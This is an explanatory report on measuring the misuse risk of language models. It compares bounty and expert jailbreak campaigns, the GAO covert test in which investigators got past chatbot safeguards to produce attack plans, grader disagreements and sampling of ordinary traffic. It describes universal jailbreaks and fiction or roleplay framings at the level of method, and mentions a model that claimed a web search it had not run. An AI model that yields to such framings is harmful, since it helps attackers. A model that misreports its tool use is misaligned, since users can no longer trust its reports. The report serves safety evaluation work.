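# Measuring the misuse risk of deployed AI models: skilled attackers compared with ordinary use

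## What the different numbers measure

The misuse risk of a language model is the risk that people will use it to do harm, such as building a weapon, breaking into a computer network or defrauding someone. Developers and outside testers estimate this risk largely by counting how often a model gives help that its developer's rules prohibit. Some pay skilled attackers to try to get that help, while others sample customers' conversations with the finished product. A model can give prohibited help to nearly every skilled attacker and still do so in only a few of every hundred thousand ordinary conversations, so the meaning of a percentage depends heavily on which method produced it.

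### Refusals, filters and graders

The first protection is the model's own behaviour. In safety training, the developer teaches the model to decline prohibited requests (a refusal) or to answer them harmlessly. Many products add filters, which are separate programs. An input filter checks what the user sends, an output filter checks what the model writes, and either can stop the exchange. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for such failures, by people or by models they direct.

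A published rate may cover all of these layers or only one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, gives jailbreak results for the model alone, without the filters that guard the public product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 also leaves out the live monitoring used in production, but it gives results for openly harmful requests in two configurations. When testers reached the model directly, with no standing instructions, 3.66% of its responses facilitated the harm. On the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions before each conversation, the figure was 1.46%.

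A grader also has to decide whether each response counts as a failure. For thousands of responses, the grader is usually another language model. Graders make mistakes and apply different definitions of failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used several graders to score one family of attacks on three small open models. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% according to a crude grader that only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% according to a language model that also judged how specific and convincing the answer was. Many responses contained neither a refusal nor any help. In a batch of 50 responses that the researchers read from one of the models, 31 only restated the request.

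Even a grader built for the purpose can change a result substantially. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% for its own grader. If those are shares of the hazardous and harmless responses respectively, the grader would label about 35% of a model's responses hazardous when only 10% were.

### Four correct figures for one model

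Accurate measures of the same model's misuse risk can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month. In 200 of them the user asks for prohibited help, and in 10 of those 200 the model gives it. The model has failed in 5% of the conversations with a harmful request and 0.001% of all conversations. The developer then hires ten experts to attack the same model. They make 200 attempts each, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 2%. Every expert succeeds at least once, so the success rate per attacker is 100%.

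All four figures are correct. The experts did worse per attempt than the public did per request, which can easily happen because experts tend to seek the help that a developer guards most heavily, and many of their attempts are probes that they expect to fail. The 200 requests from the public may be spread over every rule in the policy, including some that the model applies loosely.

The table below lists the quantities that people most often confuse. We also assume that the model declined the 190 requests it did not help with, that each conversation contains one response, that no other response broke a rule, and that the experts worked through a list of 50 prohibited tasks and got help with 20.

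| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success per attempt | Attempts that produce prohibited output | All attempts | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Attack success per attacker | Attackers who succeed at least once | All attackers | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Attack success per harmful goal | Prohibited tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds | All prohibited tasks tried | 20 of 50 (40%) |
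| Refusal rate | Requests that the model declines | A stated set of requests | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Violating-output rate | Responses that break the developer's content rules, whatever the user intended | All responses in real traffic | 10 of 1,000,000 (0.001%) |
| Misuse rate | Cases in which a person with a harmful aim gets help toward it | Conversations, users or units of time | Unknown until someone knows what the users were after |

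Most of the gap between 2% and 100% comes from repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 0.02 and *K* at 200, this is about 98%, so the developer should have expected nearly every expert to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others.

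Research papers often use "attack success rate" to mean the share of goals that attackers achieve, though the phrase suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading for this reason in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A study that allows more tries at each goal will report a higher rate for the same model, which is one reason researchers dispute whether rates from different studies can be compared.

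Testers use other units too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a red-teaming company, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. OpenAI also reports a measure from the defender's side, in which the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* of an attacker's attempts. Anthropic describes part of the outside testing of Opus 5 in hours. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, while 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of reliably jailbreaking each model, which was less than $300 for two of the four models tested. Hours and dollars measure the time and money an attacker needs, which a percentage alone does not.

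A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests it covers. Developers want a high rate on harmful requests, but refusing an acceptable request is an error, called over-refusal. Anthropic reports an over-refusal rate of 0.09% for Opus 5 without standing instructions and 0.47% on claude.ai. Careful evaluators publish both rates together because a model could refuse every harmful request by declining everything. Anthropic's headline figure for harmful requests, 96.34% without standing instructions, is the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. It is not a refusal rate, because it also counts responses that steer the user somewhere safe without flatly declining.

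### Expert attacks, plain harmful requests and ordinary use

The rates above also depend on the kind of input the model receives. An expert attack is an attempt to defeat the safeguards by someone with some skill at it. A plain harmful request asks openly for prohibited help and uses no technique to get around the safeguards. Ordinary use is whatever a product's users send, and nearly all of it is harmless.

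The two conditions people most often confuse are plain harmful requests and ordinary use. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark takes its baseline from 1,200 prompts in twelve hazard categories, sent to the model unaltered. MLCommons describes these as the conditions of "a naïve, non-adversarial user". None of the prompts uses a trick, but each was included because it touches on a hazard, whereas a typical user wants help with an email or a spreadsheet. The benchmark then applies attacks to the same prompts and reports how far the model's safety score falls. According to MLCommons, 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack. That result compares expert-style attacks with plain harmful requests and does not measure ordinary use.

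In the invented example, harmful requests made up 200 of 1,000,000 conversations, or 0.02%, and the model helped with 5% of them, so it gave prohibited help in 0.001% of all conversations. A benchmark of plain harmful requests can at best estimate the 5%. The 0.02% has to be measured from traffic. If it were ten times larger, the rate of prohibited help per conversation would be too, with no change in the model or its benchmark score. The benchmark's estimate of the 5% is also uncertain, because people who want prohibited help may not word their requests as a benchmark author would, or ask about the same mix of topics.

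Benchmarks can also include requests that don't deserve refusal, so a model may be scored as unsafe for giving an acceptable answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models had complied surprisingly often, in 31% to 52% of cases, without a jailbreak. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two.

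A sample of real conversations can also misrepresent ordinary use. OpenAI draws one of its standard test sets from production data (conversations with a deployed product), but it selects cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". To estimate how often something happens in ordinary use, an analyst has to sample conversations regardless of whether they look dangerous.

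Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled this way across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and they give some of their rates per 100,000. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, so their denominator doesn't cover all use of the product. Developers keep user conversations private, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, so researchers outside the companies can rarely do the same, and the best evidence on ordinary use tends to come from the firms that sell the models.

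Some published scores deliberately mix different kinds of input. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. Models score higher for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The index may suit a customer who wants a single ranking, but it is not the probability of any particular event, because its requests do not come from a single population.

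### Violating outputs and misuse

A violating output is text that breaks the developer's content rules. Misuse depends on what a person is trying to do with the text, so either can occur without the other.

One of the users in the ten conversations where the model gave prohibited help may be a novelist who wants a villain's scheme to sound plausible. Another may be a tester who wanted to see whether the safeguards worked and stopped once they failed. A grader would correctly mark both responses as violations, but neither user has come any closer to harming anyone. Graders often can't tell from the transcript whether a user means harm, because someone with a harmful aim can also claim to be writing a novel and may type exactly the same words as an honest writer. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures in several areas clustered in requests of this kind, presented as a mockup, a piece of fiction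 or a roleplay.

Misuse is harder to detect when no single output breaks the rules. Someone preparing a fraud might ask for a polite business letter, then an explanation of how a certain kind of invoice works, then a grammar check. Each answer is acceptable, so a grader that looks for forbidden content won't flag any of them. A refusal can also give a malicious user some help, even though a count of refusals would record it as a success. When Anthropic tested requests for help with coordinated fake posting on social media, Opus 5 sometimes explained its refusal at such length that the user could have anticipated how platforms detect the practice.

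Evidence of a user's intent is sometimes spread over many messages. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user may be planning, but the conversation as a whole does. A plan spread over several conversations would be even harder to recognise.

Small changes to the invented example show how the violating-output rate and the misuse rate can differ. Suppose that three of the ten users who got prohibited help meant no harm, and that five other people with harmful aims got useful help from answers that broke no rule. The violating-output rate stays at 10 per million conversations, but the misuse rate is 12 per million, and only seven of those twelve cases are violations. Counting users instead of requests also changes the result. If the 200 harmful requests came from 40 people, and eight of them got the prohibited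 help they wanted, then 20% of the users who asked for such help received it, compared with 5% of requests.

Violations are harder to count when they are rare. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms across the million conversations, mixed in with the ten real violations.

Developers also track failures in live traffic that have nothing to do with harmful users. One of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked was a model using a web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. It belongs in a count of misbehaviour, but anyone who treated an overall misbehaviour rate as a misuse rate would count it as harm done by users.

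### Which number should carry the weight

People who assess misuse risk disagree about where to start. Some start with the best available attacker, because one capable person who gets through may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if such people are rare. Others start with what users actually do, because any harm has to come from real conversations, and a test that resembles none of them is a poor guide to how often harm will occur. A third group starts with how much harmful users gain from the model, called uplift, because help they could get just as easily from another tool adds little to the danger.

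Many people combine the two views. Williams and colleagues, who argue for measuring ordinary use, still call traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe failures. Anthropic grades a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and also by how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

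## The case for testing with skilled attackers

The argument for testing first with the best available attacker has three premises. One capable person may be enough to cause a catastrophe, at least with something like a biological weapon. Such a person will adapt to the safeguards. Once anyone finds a reliable way past them, other people can copy it, including many who couldn't have found it themselves. If all three premises hold, a developer should want to know what the best realistic attacker can get from the model, and how much time and money that takes.

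Testers who reason this way mostly look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many prohibited requests. Anthropic does so because, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, they think a model adds much to a non-expert's chance of making a weapon only if its answers are reliable (a non-expert can't check them), cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, and go into specific detail. A trick that works once on one question falls well short of that, whereas a universal jailbreak in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same distinction. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a "recipe" for repeatedly extracting accurate, harmful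 information.

Coverage matters because an attacker who gets detailed answers on most steps may still lack one that the weapon requires. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, and a less detailed answer is useless. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, in which the attacker gets partial information in the other 40% of cases, but they call it illustrative because real steps are not independent and vary in difficulty.

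### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Constitutional Classifiers are filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues set up a bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. The group included academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

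Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they warn that this method may overestimate the time. None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five, and the best participant got answers to six across several reports.

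The prototype that achieved this was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed by 23.7%. But Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated attacks, aimed only at chemical weapons, and it blocked over 95% of them. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate, and the paper gives no evidence that a version practical enough to deploy would have survived the same bounty.

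Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later ran that kind of test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the earlier type of filter to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of conversations and opened it to bounty hunters, this time with eight questions. After a self-reported average of 27 hours, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail or better.

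Anthropic then built three replacements. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. A two-stage cascade screens every exchange with a filter that needs little compute and sends suspicious ones to a better filter. The production system is also a two-stage cascade, but its first stage reads the model's internal activity and needs almost no extra compute. In the table, an attack is "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

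| System | Attack queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Findings that answered all eight | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one high-risk finding took 30 hours. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the earlier filters' rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 findings on average. If queries were independent, a system no better than the earlier one would yield one finding or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues changed the payments and the questions partway through the series, so some of the difference may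 come from those changes.

### Expert hours at the UK institute

AISI relies on its own experts. Davies says his team broke one model in about ten minutes but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the same difference as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse. The team had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

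The improvement is also narrow. On a single model, Davies's team needed around five hours to get help with biological misuse but only around ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful help. The latest models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment by companies, such as in separate filters for biological requests. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and a standard measure of capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

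These differences explain how a developer can truthfully report strong safeguards while users are posting embarrassing failures online. The report may cover only the few topics the developer guards most heavily, and the failures may involve other topics.

### The Accountability Office's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the products that customers use without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most used platforms that spring: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb intended to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. On each one, investigators used common techniques to get past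 these safeguards and had an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded they were largely viable, though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell from the outcome alone how much the models contributed.

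OpenAI complained in its reply to GAO that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' material. Anthropic objected that GAO could not measure what the investigators had gained from the models because it had no comparison with people working without one, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work. Anthropic also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

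Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates some accounts more strictly than others and that GAO's paid American accounts fell in a lower-risk group. All four companies said they had improved their products since. OpenAI reran the prompts behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the new model refused the prompts behind three responses that had fallen short of the company's policies. GAO's report does not include an independent check of that test.

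One verified success proves that a safeguard can fail, and GAO obtained four. These successes do not give a failure rate, because the four projects do not represent any known population of attackers or requests. One organisation chose the scenarios and ran a single project on each platform. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such projects, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, at the 95% confidence level. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare platforms.

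The same test looks very different if we count responses instead of projects. If OpenAI's three failures were the only ones among the 325 responses, ChatGPT broke the company's rules less than 1% of the time. One of the companies gave GAO another tally of more than 300 prompts, in which roughly a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO granted that these results almost show off the safeguards. But his investigators still got the information they were after, which is decisive for anyone who reasons from the worst case.

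### Whether attack results can be compared

People use attack results to rank models, judge new defences and track progress over time. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. In their account, an attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and what resources and information the attackers have. Two rates are comparable only if the probabilities are worth comparing and each study measures its own probability accurately.

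Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with medicine. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the researchers counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one. These figures can't show that the new treatment is better. No competent medical study would make this comparison, but they find that red-teaming studies often make the same kind of mistake, for example by comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries.

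The second condition fails when graders disagree about harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two small models. Across graders and models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader put the older model at 4.4% and the newer one at 1.9%. Another reversed the ranking, with 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human reader found little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%), though only one person did the labelling.

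Better software would remove some of these errors, but testers would still disagree about whether some outputs are harmful. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for a weapon that wouldn't work but not an absurd fake news story that nobody would believe, and they acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably choose differently. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* after interviewing 22 practitioners. The practitioners' choices of prompts, categories and metrics largely determined what their tests treated as harmful.

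Testers can answer part of this objection by measuring the time or cost of a first success. A success rate is an average over the attacks the researchers included. If GAO had added a thousand prompts that were bound to fail, its success rate per prompt would have dropped sharply, but the investigators would still have had four plans. Time to first success does not depend on such additions, and it is closer to what is needed for the worst-case argument, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

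The rest of the objection still applies. Testers must decide what counts as a success, and under Anthropic's rules an answer with half the detail qualifies. The result also depends on what the attackers already know. Davies's team broke the weaker model in ten minutes by using a public attack it already knew, so the 40-fold increase in time is the difference between reusing an old method and searching for a new one. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

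The hours a successful attacker spent can greatly understate the effort needed to find an attack. The one high-risk attack on Anthropic's production system took its finder 30 hours, but bounty hunters as a group spent about 1,736 hours to produce it. An attacker who starts today can't know whether they will be as lucky, so the group's total is a better guide to how long someone of similar skill should expect to spend.

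### How well the premises hold

The premise that one capable person is enough fits weapons of mass destruction far better than fraud or harassment, where the damage grows with the number of people involved. A developer worried about fraud needs to know how many users get help and how often, which no attack campaign measures. Even someone seeking such a weapon has other obstacles to overcome. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that the importance of GAO's result depends on the defences beyond the chatbot, most of which it considers unfinished.

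There is good evidence that attackers adapt. Bounty hunters found universal jailbreaks in a deployable version of Anthropic's filters after the prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But defenders also adapt. Davies's team reports the flaws it finds to OpenAI and Anthropic and helps fix them, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic restructured its safeguards entirely because of one flaw that government testers found. The time needed to jailbreak a system can therefore rise or fall after it is measured.

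The people who would gain most from a model's help with a weapon are those who know little about weapons, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be good at jailbreaking. A test with skilled attackers may therefore reveal little about the people the developer most fears, unless skilled attackers share what they find.

The evidence on sharing jailbreaks is mixed. The public attack that broke AISI's weaker model in ten minutes would presumably have worked for many other people. But none of the successful reports in Anthropic's first bounty used the well-known public jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models. A method that spreads widely also reaches the developer, who can train filters to catch it. None of these exercises measured how long a shared jailbreak keeps working, which we would need to know to judge how much one expert's success helps everyone else.

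A jailbreak copied from someone else may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. This gives a non-expert's potential victims some protection, because the non-expert can't tell which answers are wrong. That protection may not last, since the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's abilities less.

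Even if we accept all three premises, someone has to decide who the "best realistic attacker" is. Anthropic's first bounty hunters received a description of the system and were told which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get. But they had no financial reason to continue once an answer reached half detail, and a $15,000 bounty is small to a well-funded group. AISI's experts have spent years on this work and are probably better at it than nearly anyone who would misuse a model. Direct comparisons are needed to measure how much these differences in skill change the results.

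### What follows when a campaign fails

A campaign that finds no jailbreak is much weaker evidence about a system's security than one that succeeds. In the bounty on Anthropic's two-stage cascade, attackers made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

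Experts can also wrongly conclude that a flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were unexploitable, but after further work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack would let an outsider take over a user's session, which is a different danger from a user seeking prohibited help, but it shows that testers who fail at first may succeed with more work.

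A failed campaign can still help estimate the minimum effort needed to succeed. Suppose bounty hunters attacking the production system would find a universal jailbreak once every *T* hours on average, at a constant rate. The chance of finding none in 1,736 hours is then e^(−1,736/*T*). If *T* is 1,000, this is about 18%, so the failure would be unsurprising. If *T* is 580, it is about 5%, so values much below that look unlikely. FAR.AI makes a similar estimate in dollars in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), putting the cost of a universal jailbreak above $14,200 for the two models that its search failed to break.

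The constant rate is a generous assumption, because hours spent by different people don't simply add up. In Anthropic's tests of the exchange classifier, the one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. A hundred people who each give up after ten hours might never find it, despite spending 1,000 hours in total. The estimate also applies only to the version tested and to attackers with similar skills and tools. Anthropic's 1,736 hours are therefore good evidence about what bounty hunters can do to its production system, but much weaker evidence about what a patient team with automated tools can do, like the one that broke the two-stage cascade.

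## The case for measuring ordinary use

How often a model gives its users prohibited help depends partly on what they ask for, so even a perfect estimate of how long an expert needs to jailbreak it would not show how often this happens. Williams and colleagues, along with others at OpenAI, therefore want developers to estimate failure rates from samples of real conversations. Many researchers who study AI systems in their social setting also want more evidence from ordinary use.

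### Why chosen prompts cannot give a rate

A model's failure rate in use is an average over all the kinds of conversation people have with it, weighted by how common each kind is. Testers who pick prompts that are likely to provoke failure change those weights, so a new model can do better on their test than the old one while failing more often in use. Suppose 0.02% of conversations are hard cases of the kind testers collect. The old model fails in 50% of the hard cases and in 1 in 100,000 of the other conversations. The new model fails in 25% of the hard cases and in 20 in 100,000 of the others. The failure rate on the test has halved, but the rate across all conversations has risen from about 11 to about 25 per 100,000.

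OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this problem selection bias, because testers build evaluations around failures they already have in mind. When a failure's frequency changed substantially between models, replayed conversations predicted the change better than OpenAI's own set of challenging prompts did. A red team's makeup and instructions also affect which risks it finds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related criticism, that in-house teams favour the developer's categories of harm over the ones users might describe.

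Advocates of measuring ordinary use also point out that common failures mostly hurt people who have not attacked anything. Someone may trust a fact that the model invented or come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, and Sheahan and Carroll tracked both kinds of failure. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends field testing, in which people use a system for realistic tasks, alongside red-teaming. Researchers could then see whether the weaknesses that attackers find also appear in regular use, and whether repeated use creates new ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that testers should look for long-term effects, such as changes in how users behave.

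This argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse, where someone intends the harm. It also applies to misuse if most people with harmful aims simply ask for what they want, but we would need to look at traffic to know whether they do.

Developers can also check a forecast about ordinary use once the model is released, whereas an attack campaign produces no comparable forecast. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur, and later compared them with real traffic. If it had predicted 10 cases per 100,000 and found 100, the error would have been obvious.

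OpenAI still sees a need for attack testing because its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### The precedent in social media

Social media companies have published rates of this kind for years. YouTube publishes the Violative View Rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions, leaving out spam. Because the rate counts views rather than videos, a prohibited video watched a million times raises it far more than one watched ten times. When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 0.16% to 0.18%, down more than 70% from three years earlier.

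Meta publishes similar figures, called prevalence, for separate kinds of content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, down from 0.19–0.20%. On Instagram, the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta attributes this to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. YouTube says its rate rose slightly in 2025 because it tightened its rules on gambling. An AI developer that changed its grader or content policy would also find it hard to tell whether a trend in violating outputs was real. It could regrade a sample of old conversations with the new grader or policy to see how much of the change remained.

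The sampling method carries over easily to chatbots, and a developer could publish a separate rate for each rule with a range of uncertainty.

The rate is a weaker measure of harm for private conversations than for videos. Much of the harm from a violent video comes from people seeing it, so the number of views is a reasonable proxy. In a private conversation, the person who reads a prohibited answer has often asked for it. If they misuse it, the victim is usually someone who doesn't appear in the data, and one answer could do more damage than a million others.

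Private conversations are also harder to check. Outsiders can watch a public video and dispute a reviewer's decision, which they can't do with a stranger's chat. A platform can at least remove a video before more people see it, but a developer can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

### NIST's side-by-side test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried testing the same applications with attackers and with ordinary users. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) introduced the programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which has three levels. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts, red-teaming uses people who try to make the application fail, and field testing uses people who have ordinary tasks to do. NIST included field testing because red-teaming cannot show directly whether a failure occurs in regular use. A large field test could show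 how often people are harmed and who they are.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. In the three scenarios, a TV guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a meal planner had to respect the user's diet, and a travel planner had to give accurate information. These tasks are mild substitutes for more serious ones. In the instructions that NIST (2025) published, TV spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information. Red teamers had to break each application's guardrails, its rules about what to share and what to withhold. Field testers chatted with the application until they felt they had the information they needed.

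Any adult living in the United States could enrol in the red-teaming exercise, and 457 people did so in autumn 2024, according to Kennedy and colleagues. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report detailed results for three of the applications, based on questionnaires from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and on expert annotations of 196 sessions. They converted these into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not do its job reliably.

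| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score at a different level. NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed, and the scores have no margins of error.

The TV guide did worst in field testing mainly because users found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Its field-testing score for revealing spoilers was 0, the lowest possible risk. The high overall score is therefore not evidence that ordinary users saw more prohibited content than attackers did.

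The meal planner did much worse on the fixed prompts than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that experts noticed, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. Faults that users missed can't easily explain the whole difference, because experts who annotated the field testers' conversations also gave a fairly low score, 3.56. Some of the prompts were odd, such as one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the high scores came from small samples.

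The experts' scores for guardrail violations come closest to measuring misuse. They were higher under red-teaming than in field testing for all three applications, at 3.87 against 3.42 for the travel planner, 5.40 against 3.26 for the TV guide, and 4.24 against 2.50 for the meal planner. We would expect attackers to cause more violations, but the scores are not failure rates and also count cases in which the application withheld permitted information. Violations were hard to identify even with such simple rules. In one set of 741 judgments about whether an application had broken a guardrail, annotators chose "unable to determine" 111 times.

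The pilot shows that results from one kind of test may not hold in another, but it can't give a misuse rate because NIST assigned the field testers their tasks, and none had a harmful aim. A full evaluation might include several thousand field testers, which would at least make the differences between levels easier to interpret. NIST (2026) still lists ARIA among its evaluation projects.

### Severe cases, large numbers and new attackers

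An overall failure rate counts every violation equally, so it can fall while the worst failures become more common. Suppose a product has 1 billion conversations a month and produces prohibited output in 10 of every million, the same rate as in the earlier invented example. The violations might break down as follows.

| Severity | Example | Rate per million | Number per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An obscene insult | 9 | 9,000 |
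| Serious | A convincing script for a fraud | 0.99 | 990 |
| Extreme | Substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction | 0.01 | 10 |

If the developer prevented all ten extreme cases, the overall rate would fall by only 0.1%. If it halved the insults while the extreme cases tripled, the overall rate would fall by about 45%, and the product would look much safer.

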